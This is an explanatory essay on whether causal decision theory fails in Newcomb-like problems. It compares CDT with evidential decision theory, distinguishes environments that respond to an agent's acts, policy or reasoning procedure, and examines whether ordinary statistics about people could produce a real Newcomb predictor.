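# The failure cases of causal decision theory, and whether they need an environment that reads the agent's mind

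## What does causal decision theory recommend, and what would count as failing?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. In most versions, the agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The versions differ in which probabilities they use. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by their expected effects and holds fixed the agent's beliefs about everything the act cannot influence. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), ranks acts by how good the agent should expect the world to be, given that it performs the act.

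The two theories usually agree. They disagree in Newcomb-like problems, where an act is evidence about something that matters but that the act does not cause. Robert Nozick published the first of these in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. Agents who follow CDT appear to do badly in many of the cases philosophers have built since, and defenders often reply that the cases are fantasies about mind readers. This debate mixes two questions. The first is whether the environment's payoffs depend on how the agent reasons, or only on what the agent does or would do. The second is whether CDT's advice is wrong. These questions are separate because CDT could give the right advice in an environment that reads minds, and could give the wrong advice in an ordinary one.

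### Acts, states and two formulas

An agent chooses among acts. The outcome of an act depends on the state of the world, and the agent has a credence in each state, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the agent values it. In cases about money, dollar amounts can usually serve as utilities.

The states need some care. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Weirich describes a student who reasons that if he is going to pass his exam, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as something that studying leaves alone. CDT avoids the mistake by using hypotheses about what depends on what as its states. David Lewis, one of the theory's founders, called them dependency hypotheses. Each one,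 K, is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its act. The value of an act A is then

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K), summed over every K,

where P(K) is the agent's credence in K and u(A, K) is the utility of doing A if K is true. Suppose the student has a credence of 0.5 that he would pass only if he studied, 0.3 that he would pass either way and 0.2 that he would fail either way. A pass is worth 10 to him and studying costs him 1. Studying scores 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and not studying scores 0.3 × 10 = 3.

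EDT uses a different sum:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S), summed over every state S.

P(S | A) is the probability of S conditional on A, roughly the credence the agent would have in S on learning that it does A. The definition doesn't involve causation, so the student can use "pass" and "fail" as his states. If his choice is no evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true, his chance of passing is 0.8 given that he studies and 0.3 given that he does not, and he gets the same 7 and 3. We could also use the Ks as the states in EDT. EDT would then differ from CDT only in using P(K | A) instead of P(K), so the theories can disagree only when the act is evidence about K. The letters U and V follow Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), where V measures how welcome an act is as news and U measures how well it serves the agent's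 goals.

### Newcomb's problem

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast this choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

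| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is 99% accurate, then whichever choice the agent makes, there is a 0.99 probability that the predictor foresaw it. Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the expected value of two-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and with these payoffs it would do so at any accuracy well above 50%.

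CDT uses two dependency hypotheses here, one on which the million is in the box and one on which it is not. Call the agent's credence in the first p. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so it is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is. A CDT agent that is confident it will two-box should set p at about 0.01, which makes two-boxing worth $11,000, the same value EDT gives. But CDT values one-boxing at $10,000 for that agent, while EDT values it at $990,000.

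The argument for two-boxing works without the formula. The million is either already in the box or not, and in both cases the agent ends up $1,000 richer by taking both boxes. This is a dominance argument, because one act does better than the other in every state. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) quotes a version by James Joyce in which a psychologist stops you on Monday on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The Friday before, he deposited a million dollars in your account if he expected you to refuse. The deposit has already been made or not, so it is hard to see how refusing the bill could increase your bank balance.

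One-boxers answer that dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and here they are not. Nozick stated and rejected this position in 1969, because a choice can be a symptom of an inherited condition without influencing it. Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) printed Nozick's comments on letters from readers of *Scientific American*. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Many one-boxers thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick pointed out that two-boxers fully expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes. Recent treatments of the problem include *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026).

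### Four charges

Critics who say CDT fails have meant at least four different things, and a case that supports one charge may not support the others.

The mildest kind of failure is that followers of CDT win less on average. In Newcomb's problem they typically leave with $1,000 while one-boxers leave with a million, but they have not lost anything they had. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) observe in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that a CDT agent may realise that the opaque box will be empty, and would then refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play. They also note that every theory does worse than a rival in some problem, since one can always imagine a problem that pays people for using the rival theory.

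A failure is more serious if the agent pays out money when it could have refused for free. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who predicts the buyer moderately well and offers boxes that CDT tells the buyer to purchase, at an average loss. Someone who thinks Newcomb's problem is too rare to worry about has a reason to worry about this case, because the seller profits and so has a motive to arrange it. However, the average loss is calculated by conditioning on the purchase, as EDT does. By CDT's own calculation, the purchase looks profitable when the buyer makes it.

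A Dutch book avoids the need to agree first on which expectation to use. It is a set of offers, each acceptable to the agent at the time, that together guarantee a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer construct one by extending their case over two days. But the argument needs a premise about when a sequence of choices is rational. Weirich reports a common view that a sequence is rational if each choice in it is, and a causalist who holds this view can accept the guaranteed loss without conceding that the agent chose irrationally.

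The fourth charge is that the advice is plainly wrong, or that the agent is sure to regret taking it. Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* constructs a case in which CDT recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose over a bet that she is certain to win, and Ahmed considers the theory refuted on that ground alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer is sure to feel regret, because as soon as he has paid he will believe that his box is worth less than its price. Newcomb's problem involves no such regret, since a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty is glad of the thousand and still thinks that one-boxing would have left him with nothing. So Newcomb's problem supports the first charge but not the second or third, and it supports the fourth only for people who already find two-boxing absurd.

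### "Why ain'cha rich?"

David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) answers the one-boxers' taunt that if two-boxers are so smart, they ought to be rich. Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that he never had any choice about the million, because there was no million to get by the time he chose, and that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Following Gibbard and Harper, he argued that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the irrationality he predicts, irrational people will get rich, but their wealth doesn't show which choice was rational. The two-boxer in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* replies more bluntly, telling her rival that "you had more money in front of you".

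Wells develops this reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. The one-boxer's argument begs the question if its premise is that a rational choice maximises expected return, since "expected return" here is EDT's V. A better version is an inference to the best explanation, on which one-boxers are richer because they choose well. Against this, Wells imagines an observer who puts $1 million in the opaque box of anyone with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to one-box, one-boxers will be richer on average, even though each of them gives up $1,000 by one-boxing. They are richer because of their opportunities, and Wells thinks the same is true in Newcomb's problem, with some feature of the brain in place of eye colour.

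The parallel shows that a gap in winnings can have nothing to do with how well people choose. But I doubt that it settles Newcomb's problem. An agent who knows the colour of her own eyes learns nothing about the opaque box from her choice, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is still evidence about what the opaque box contains, and the feature that earns the million leads people to one-box.

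Lewis called the argument a standoff, even with this reply. He asked whether one-boxers must at least grant that a predictor could make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be, and he concluded that they need not. Suppose a predictor promises a million to anyone he expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, the promise makes one-boxing excellent news, so EDT ranks it first and it is no longer the irrational choice. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing. If EDT ranks the two equally, the predictor never leaves the million, so two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 and the two are not equal after all. The story contradicts itself in every version, so one-boxers can consistently deny that predictable riches ever go to the irrational.

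EDT's followers can end up poor too. If both boxes are transparent, EDT also recommends two-boxing, and Greene points out that its followers then end up as poor as CDT's. Wells goes further with a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000 with no added benefit. Before she chooses, a predictor sets a light based on the box's contents and a forecast of whether she will buy it. She can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to see it. Whatever the light shows, buying the box becomes the better news, so an EDT agent who looks will buy. She foresees this and pays not to look. With a perfect predictor, she loses $1,000 on average, while a CDT agent, who looks and takes the box for free, gains $1,000.

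Greene thinks the real dispute is over whether to test acts or whole decision theories. Two-boxing earns more if we compare acts and hold the prediction fixed, but theories that recommend one-boxing earn more if we compare theories and let the predictor respond to each. Causalists can accept both results. They can also agree that someone who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake when the time comes.

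*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) presents the dispute over causal decision theory as a short play. Professor Causey walks down a corridor sticking his finger into electrical outlets, and each one shocks him. The outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that the person will touch it, it shocks them whether or not they do, and the shock is slightly worse if they don't. If it predicts that they won't touch it, it doesn't shock them, and it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it after all. Touching is better in both cases, and the outlet has made its prediction before Causey reaches out. Nobody has ever heard the melody. Ms. Neutra, a potential donor, notices that the people who leave the outlets alone never get hurt.

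Neutra compares people who touch with people who do not. Causey compares his shock with the worse one he would otherwise have had. Both comparisons are accurate, and neither speaker gives the other a reason to switch. William Bamberger, an economist whose letter appears in Gardner's column, had likewise argued decades earlier that one-boxers calculate the average payoffs of two groups of people, not the alternative payoffs open to one person.

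In the second scene, Professor Evidentia prepares to fire a stun gun at Neutra for Neutra's own good. Last week, a device predicted whether Evidentia would fire, and gave Neutra twenty shocks if it predicted that she would refrain. Firing is therefore evidence that Neutra gets only one shock in total, and refraining is evidence that she gets twenty, but firing can only add to the shocks Neutra has already had. When Neutra tries to tell her what happened last week, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because either answer would remove her reason to fire.

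Neutra decides that both professors are mad. They reply that they face the same problem apart from surface details, and that almost no decision theorist holds a view on which both are irrational. Elga agrees with them, and suspects that the surface details mislead our intuitions in at least one of the scenes. For instance, readers may tacitly suspect that the outlets are ordinary, and if Causey took that possibility seriously enough, CDT would tell him not to touch them. A causalist can use this to explain why Causey looks foolish. Elga also records the critic's reply that touching an ordinary outlet is silly because people who touch it usually get shocked and people who refrain do not, which is just as true of the outlets in Causey's corridor.

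## What does it mean for an environment to read an agent's mind?

The outlets in Elga's corridor scan the brain of everyone who approaches, but they use the scan only to predict whether the person will touch the outlet. Someone who touches it on a whim gets the same shock as Professor Causey, who touches it because of a theory. A different outlet could shock people for believing the theory, whether or not they were about to touch anything. Defenders of CDT who object to mind readers could mean either kind of outlet, but their objection is much stronger against the kind that shocks people for their beliefs.

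### Five things that payoffs can depend on

The list that follows is new here, although each of its distinctions appears somewhere in the literature.

In the simplest environments, payoffs depend on what the agent does. A vending machine delivers whatever the customer pays for and holds no information about the customer.

Payoffs can also depend on a trait correlated with the act. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of gum chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the death rate in both groups, but chewers die far more often overall because most of them have the gene.

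In Newcomb's problem, payoffs depend on a forecast of the act. Unlike a trait, a forecast can change when the agent changes her mind. A gum lover who resolves to give up gum still has the gene, but if a would-be two-boxer changes her mind before the predictor examines her, a good predictor will notice and fill the box. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) makes a similar distinction, treating the genetic cases as equivalent to a strange version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her forecasts come true by interfering with the agent's choice.

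An agent's policy includes what she would do in circumstances that never arise, as well as what she actually does. This matters when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. An agent might take one box if she sees that the million is missing and both if she sees that it is there, and she would then falsify any forecast that the predictor acted on. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids the problem by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If she would take both, she will probably find the box empty, and so lose the million because of what she would have done had it been full.

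Finally, payoffs can depend on the decision procedure, which is the reasoning or program that produces the policy. In a case that Yudkowsky calls the Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence offers a parent a choice between box A, with $1,000, and box B, with $2,000. It monitors the parent's thoughts and will kill her daughter unless she chooses by alphabetical order. If she takes box A because she has worked out that this would save her daughter, she has used the wrong procedure and her daughter dies.

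### The swap test and the access test

Suppose two programs, Lookup and Calculator, only ever play Newcomb's problem. Lookup prints "one box" without calculating anything. Calculator works out EDT's expected values for the two acts and prints the name of the act with the higher value. Their code has almost nothing in common, but they always give the same answer, so they have the same policy.

To run the swap test, we replace an agent's procedure with another that has the same policy and see whether the payoffs change. If Newcomb's predictor is equally accurate about both programs, replacing Calculator with Lookup doesn't change the payoffs. An environment that fines any program for doing multiplication would fine Calculator but not Lookup.

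A trait usually passes this test too, since a person's genes stay the same when she starts to reason differently. To tell a trait from a forecast, we have to swap in a procedure with a different policy. Suppose a program called Grabber, which always prints "both boxes", replaces Lookup before the predictor arrives. A predictor that forecasts the act will leave the opaque box empty. If the million depended on the age of the computer instead, the box would contain the same amount for Grabber as for Lookup.

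To apply the access test, we ask what the environment needs to know before the agent chooses, and whether it could learn this without examining the agent's inner workings. Newcomb's predictor could learn everything it needs by watching Lookup or Calculator play once. The environment that fines multiplication has to read the code or detect a side effect, such as Calculator's longer running time.

| Payoffs depend on | Do they change if the procedure changes but the policy does not? | What the environment needs to know before the choice |
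|---|---|---|
| The act | No | Nothing |
| A correlated trait | No, unless the trait is part of the procedure | At most, whether the agent has the trait |
| A forecast of the act | No, if the forecast is equally accurate for both procedures | Anything that predicts the act, such as past choices |
| The policy | No | What the agent would do in each circumstance that affects the payoffs |
| The procedure | Yes | How the agent reasons |

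The tests can give different results for the same case. Suppose a predictor receives Calculator's code before anyone has seen the program play. The predictor has to examine the code or run it, but only to find out the answer, and it pays Calculator exactly what it pays Lookup.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read code for this purpose. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the paper, each program can read the other's source code. The paper uses a logic of provability to build programs that can cooperate with each other even when their code differs, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. A program that cooperated only with exact copies of itself would fail the swap test, because it would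 defect against an opponent that behaved identically but had an extra blank line in its code.

In practice, a predictor who wants to know only the output may still treat two procedures differently because one is harder to read. Yudkowsky discusses a driver who has to judge whether a stranded traveller will keep a promise to pay for a lift. The driver cares only about the money, but some travellers may blush more readily than others because of how they reason, and the driver will trust them less. Whether a traveller gets the lift then depends partly on their procedure.

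In a footnote to his original 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to decide by flipping a coin. Yudkowsky concludes that this predictor responds to the procedure, since someone who one-boxes on the toss of a coin does worse than someone who one-boxes after thinking about it. I think this depends on whether the predictor can foresee the toss. If the toss is truly unpredictable, the coin-flipper's policy is to one-box half the time, not always, so the two agents have different policies and the swap test doesn't apply to them. Nozick's rule penalizes the procedure itself only if the predictor can foresee how the coin will land and leaves the box empty anyway.

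We also can't run the swap test on a record of past results alone, because we need to know the mechanism that produces the payoffs. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines and two genotypes. Vaccine B makes people with one genotype sick for a month and people with the other sick for a day. Everyone who has taken B so far happens to have the first genotype, and everyone who took vaccine A was sick for a week, so from the record the length of the illness seems to depend only on the act.

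### Formal versions

Several formal models have the swap test built in, because their payoffs can depend on the agent's policy but not on the procedure behind it.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards that depend on the states and its acts. In their Newcomblike decision process, the rewards and the movements between states can also depend directly on the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each act in each state.

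Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. Let p be the probability with which the policy one-boxes. The opaque box holds 10 units with probability p and is otherwise empty, and two-boxing adds 5 units. One-boxing therefore has an expected reward of 10p and two-boxing has an expected reward of 10p + 5, so two-boxing is better by 5 units whatever the policy is. But the expected reward of the policy as a whole is

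p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when p is 1. An agent that always one-boxes gets 10, and an agent that always two-boxes gets 5. The model reproduces the dispute between two-boxers and one-boxers without representing the agent's reasoning at all.

Bell and colleagues point out that an environment with the agent's source code may be unable to extract exact probabilities from the code, but can always estimate them by sampling the agent's acts. People can do something similar without the code. Drivers who have often met a cautious type of self-driving car may cut in front of it because they have learnt that it rarely takes risks.

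In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer use a dependence function, F, that takes the agent's policy and returns the policies of its "dependants", the parts of the environment that vary with the agent's policy. In one of their examples, a predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent one-boxes and 0.25 if it two-boxes. If p is the probability that the agent one-boxes, then F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. The expected payoff is $750,000 for always one-boxing and $251,000 for always two-boxing. If F(p) = p, the dependant is in effect a copy of the agent. The model does not distinguish an exact copy from something that merely acts as the agent does in every relevant situation.

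The dependence function leaves out how the dependence arose, which can change what CDT recommends. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT favours two-boxing even for someone who plans her choice years before she meets the boxes. If the predictor is going to examine her tomorrow, under CDT she should bind herself to one-boxing today. The payoffs could be the same in both cases, but her plan can influence the forecast only in the second.

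Causal graphs represent this influence with arrows. A mechanised causal graph has a node for each ordinary variable and another for the mechanism that sets that variable's probabilities. The mechanism behind the agent's decision is its decision rule, which amounts to its policy when it has only one decision to make. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from the decision rule to the mechanism that produces the prediction. In CDT, we evaluate each option as if the decision were set from outside, which breaks the decision's link with the decision rule. The prediction therefore stays the same, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If we set the decision rule instead, the prediction changes with it and one-boxing earns more.

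One existing classification of Newcomb-like problems uses two features, the payoff table and the causal structure that produces the correlation between act and state. It sorts decision theories by the points at which each places its hypothetical intervention. The table alone doesn't show what the payoffs depend on. In both the gum case and Newcomb's problem, one act is better in both columns, and only the causal structure shows that the payoffs depend on a gene in the first case and a forecast in the second.

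*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* adds a variable for the decision theory that the agent follows, so it can represent effects that the other models leave out. For instance, following CDT might make someone so introspective that she becomes unhappy whatever she does. The paper first rules out such effects by assuming that U(a, d) = U(a), which means that setting both the act a and the theory d yields the same utility as setting the act alone. Newcomb's problem can violate this assumption, because a predictor who studies eye movements or neural activity may detect effects of the theory. The paper replaces it with an assumption close to the swap test, that the predictor is equally likely to forecast two-boxing under any two theories that recommend the same act to everyone. It acknowledges that this could fail if the followers of one two-boxing theory were harder to read than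 those of another.

The paper then compares theories by how a population would fare if a policymaker imposed each of them. Let Δ be the probability of a two-boxing forecast under CDT minus its probability under EDT. With the usual payoffs, people who follow CDT get $1,000 more from the transparent box than people who follow EDT, but on average Δ × $1,000,000 less from the opaque one, so they end up richer only if Δ is below 0.001. A predictor who relies only on age, sex and education can't respond to the new theory, so Δ is 0 and CDT does better, however accurate the predictor was before the policymaker intervened. If the predictor can detect the change and adapt, a Δ just above 0.001 is enough for EDT to do better.

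Yudkowsky classifies problems by which facts about the agent the mechanism may depend on. In an action-determined problem, these are limited to acts the agent has already performed. In a decision-determined problem, they also include what the agent is disposed to choose in any decision it definitely faces at some point. The mechanism may involve chance, so a problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time can still be decision-determined if the predictor is equally reliable for every decision procedure. The mechanism may not depend on the agent's whole policy, because a policy also covers choices the agent might never face.

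According to Yudkowsky, CDT does as well as any rule in action-determined problems, but other agents can beat it in decision-determined ones. He uses this distinction to answer the complaint that Newcomb's predictor punishes rational people. Someone who takes one box because it comes first in the alphabet gets the same million as someone who takes it after careful thought, so the predictor does not discriminate between ways of thinking. But two-boxers don't need that complaint, because their dominance argument works just as well when the predictor treats all procedures alike. Yudkowsky says he has not shown that CDT is irrational, but he claims that CDT agents who expect decision-determined problems would want to be a different kind of agent.

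### Environments that punish a theory by name

*Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a case called Discrimination. TDT is timeless decision theory, the one-boxing theory that Yudkowsky proposes. A predictor presents the usual two boxes. It leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the agent is running TDT, and puts in $1 million otherwise. A TDT agent can get at most $1,000, while any other agent can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. The case fails the swap test because a different program that makes all the same choices would find the $1 million. If such a program exists, the case also fails the access test, because the predictor could not distinguish the two programs by watching their choices.

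Anyone can build this environment against any theory by changing the name, so if losing in it refuted a theory, it would refute every theory. The loss also doesn't depend on how well the agent chooses. Yudkowsky describes a predictor who hates the followers of some theory Q and empties the box for them whatever they are going to do. Everyone should then take both boxes, including the Q-followers, but even this best choice leaves the Q-followers with a million dollars less than the others.

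An agent who expects such an environment may have a good reason to change how she thinks. Yudkowsky suggests that a program able to rewrite itself should respond to the Alphabetical Box by making itself choose alphabetically for that one hour, and he would think less of a program that refused. He doesn't infer that alphabetical order is a better guide to choice than expected utility. An offer of a million dollars to anyone who believed the sky was green would be a reason to acquire the belief, but not evidence that the sky is green.

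*An introduction to Newcomblike problems* offers another example of unfair treatment. Each player submits a program that prints either "green" or "blue". The host checks what your program will print and pays $10 to everyone whose program prints the other colour, so you can't win. The essay contrasts this with Newcomb's problem, where you can win by taking one box. But the colour game passes the swap test, because replacing your program with another that prints the same colour changes nobody's winnings. The host is discriminating against a particular player, and only needs to know what each program prints.

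An environment can also pass the swap test and still be biased against a theory. In another case from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the predictor simulates an agent running TDT and fills the opaque box if that agent one-boxes. The simulated agent does one-box, so the opaque box is full whoever is playing. TDT players reason the same way, so they also one-box and leave with $1,000,000, while players who take both boxes leave with $1,001,000.

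A variant works against any theory. The predictor works out which of ten boxes a follower of the theory is least likely to take, and puts a prize there. Followers find the prize at most one time in ten, and anyone else who works out where it is can take it. The payoff depends only on which box the player takes, but the predictor used one particular theory to place the prize. Newcomb's predictor needs only a forecast of what this player will do, and it fills the box for anyone it expects to take only one, whatever theory they follow.

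## Can Newcomb's problem arise from ordinary statistics about people?

Newcomb's predictor needs a forecast of one player's choice, but it doesn't need a good one. Let R be the probability that the forecast is right, and suppose it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. EDT then values one-boxing at R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so it recommends one-boxing when

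R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

This simplifies to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. CDT recommends taking both boxes at every R. The theories therefore disagree about any predictor who does at least slightly better than chance, and someone with a few statistics about people might predict that well.

### How the threshold moves with the stakes

If the large prize is M and the small one is K, the same steps give a threshold of 1/2 + K/(2M). For EDT to recommend taking one box, the predictor has to be right more than 55% of the time when the small prize is a tenth of the large one, and more than 75% of the time when it is half. If the two prizes are equal, even a perfect predictor gives EDT no reason to prefer one box.

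Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, derives a condition that also covers unequal accuracies. EDT recommends one-boxing exactly when

P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes) > K/M.

The gap is the probability of finding the million after one-boxing minus the probability of finding it after two-boxing. With the usual payoffs, the gap only has to exceed 0.001 for one-boxers to do better on average. A predictor who is right about 90% of one-boxers and only 20% of two-boxers produces a gap of 0.1, because the two probabilities are then 0.9 and 0.8.

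Nozick expected people to disagree only when the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. But the argument from average winnings works just as well at 0.6 as at 0.99, and Gallow's *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, introduces the puzzle with a predictor who is right 60% of the time. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) argues that nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could have been used to predict the choice.

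### Doubts that anyone could face the problem

Surprisingly many philosophers have thought that the problem could never arise, given how low this threshold is. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, wrote that a version with a 90% accurate predictor "never has faced and never will face any real person". J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits the whole intended description, which he took to include a highly accurate predictor. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, eventually compared Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase. Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, takes him to mean that we know no such thing can exist, even though we can't find the flaw in any one part.

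Some everyday choices are candidates for Newcomb problems. A Calvinist who resists temptation gets evidence that God chose her for heaven long ago, and a voter who goes to the polls gets evidence that like-minded people are going too. José Luis Bermúdez grants that people face these choices but denies that they are Newcomb problems. As Gallow explains, Bermúdez reserves the name for cases in which EDT and CDT disagree, and he thinks that in realistic cases people can learn the relevant facts about the prediction before they choose. He has challenged his opponents to describe one case in full and explain how a rational person could have the probabilities it requires.

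### Screening off

Bermúdez's challenge is harder than the threshold suggests. Suppose half of people have a certain trait, and 70% of those with it take one box, compared with 30% of those without it. The predictor checks for the trait and puts the million in the box of everyone who has it. In a group of 200 people, 100 take one box, and 70 of them find the million. The other 100 take both, and 30 of them find it. The predictor is right 70% of the time, and according to EDT, an agent who doesn't know whether she has the trait should value one-boxing at $700,000 and two-boxing at $301,000.

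Now suppose she knows that she has the trait. The million is there whatever she does, so even EDT assigns $1,001,000 to two-boxing and $1,000,000 to one-boxing. If she knows that she lacks the trait, the values are $1,000 and $0. In both cases the trait screens off her choice from the contents of the box, meaning that her choice gives her no further evidence about the money. EDT and CDT therefore both recommend two-boxing, even though the predictor's record is as good as before.

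However, with the usual payoffs, EDT switches to two boxes only when she is about 99.95% confident that she has the trait. If she starts out 90% confident, the probability of the million is still about 0.95 given that she takes one box and 0.79 given that she takes both. That gap of 0.16 is far above the 0.001 needed to favor one box. If the small prize were $100,000, about 94% confidence would be enough for EDT to switch.

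### Neal's conditions

The statistician Radford Neal takes up Bermúdez's challenge in *When to take one box, when to take two*. He lists thirteen conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem, many of which rule out tricks. The predictor belongs to the physical world and cannot see the future. The participants are human. Some take one box, others take both, and they include people who think carefully. Each participant has plenty of time to deliberate after the predictor fills the boxes, is free to change her mind, and cares only about the money from this one round.

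Whether ordinary statistics about people can produce Newcomb's problem depends mainly on two conditions. First, the predictor must be right with the same probability, R, about one-boxers and about two-boxers. Second, the participant's own probability that the forecast is right, given her choice, should remain R when she takes into account everything else she knows. The second condition excludes screening off.

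Neal shows how easily a Newcomb story can let the agent know the prediction before choosing. In a published vignette about a game show, an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant is, and takes both boxes. But she can see that nearly all philosophy students would do the same, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. EDT would therefore recommend taking both, just as it would if the box were transparent.

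### A predictor with a questionnaire

Neal's own predictor sorts people by ordinary facts, which might include whether they were born in North America, have ever taken a philosophy course, are shorter than 180 cm and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four facts give sixteen categories. Groups of people differ in nearly everything, including how often they go to the cinema and how well they play backgammon, so it would be a strange coincidence if all sixteen groups took one box equally often.

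Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can make both rates 77% by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. In an example with three categories, in which 80%, 10% and 70% of people take one box, the highest accuracy it can achieve equally for one-boxers and two-boxers is 70.7%.

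It is hard to learn how often each category of people takes one box, because people may not do what they say they would in a hypothetical case. Neal's predictor therefore has to start by deceiving people. It recruits a sample and uses fake evidence, perhaps from bribed witnesses, to convince them that it already predicts with a certain accuracy. Then it watches what they choose. If their choices don't allow that accuracy, it tries again with new people and a lower figure, until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. After that it can stop lying, and later participants will have true beliefs based on genuine evidence. Neal admits that this process might not settle on any figure above 0.5005, but he sees little reason to expect that.

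A 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gives a rough idea of how well ordinary data can predict people's choices in Newcomb's problem. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the session, although no such program existed, and 65% took only one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on those earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures probably overstate how well the rule would work on new people, since it was chosen using the same 40 responses. The stakes were also only about a dollar, and the participants had little time to think.

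### What the participant may know

Neal needs the predictor to be accurate and the participant to lack the knowledge that would screen off her choice. He calculates what a participant should believe when the predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7 and she has no prior view about which choice is more common in any category.

| What the participant knows | Her probability that the forecast is right, given her choice |
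|---|---|
| Her category and how the predictor treats it | Depends only on how the predictor treats her category, so her choice is no evidence about the box |
| Everything about the categories except which one she is in | 0.70 |
| Her category, which is one of two equally large ones | 0.70 |
| Her category, which contains 80% of people | 0.72 |
| Her category, which contains 20% of people | 0.63 |

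Neal's condition is harder to meet when she has strong expectations about how people in her category choose. In his most extreme example, she should think the forecast is right with probability 0.77 if she takes one box and only 0.29 if she takes both, which badly violates the condition. But the probability of the million is still 0.77 after one-boxing and 0.71 after two-boxing, more than fifty times the gap required for EDT to recommend one-boxing. His condition is therefore stricter than it needs to be for the two theories to disagree.

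Participants also know a lot about themselves that no questionnaire covers, including how their own deliberation is going. Someone who thinks of an unusual argument for taking both boxes may believe that the predictor could not have anticipated it. Neal models this by adding private categories, such as getting a headache while thinking about the problem. If the participant has no reason to treat one private category differently from another, her probability stays at 0.7. If she knows that she is in a private category with only 20% of people, her probability falls to 0.56, which is still enough for EDT to recommend one box. The predictor can also keep its categories secret, so that she can't tell whether she is typical of the one she is in.

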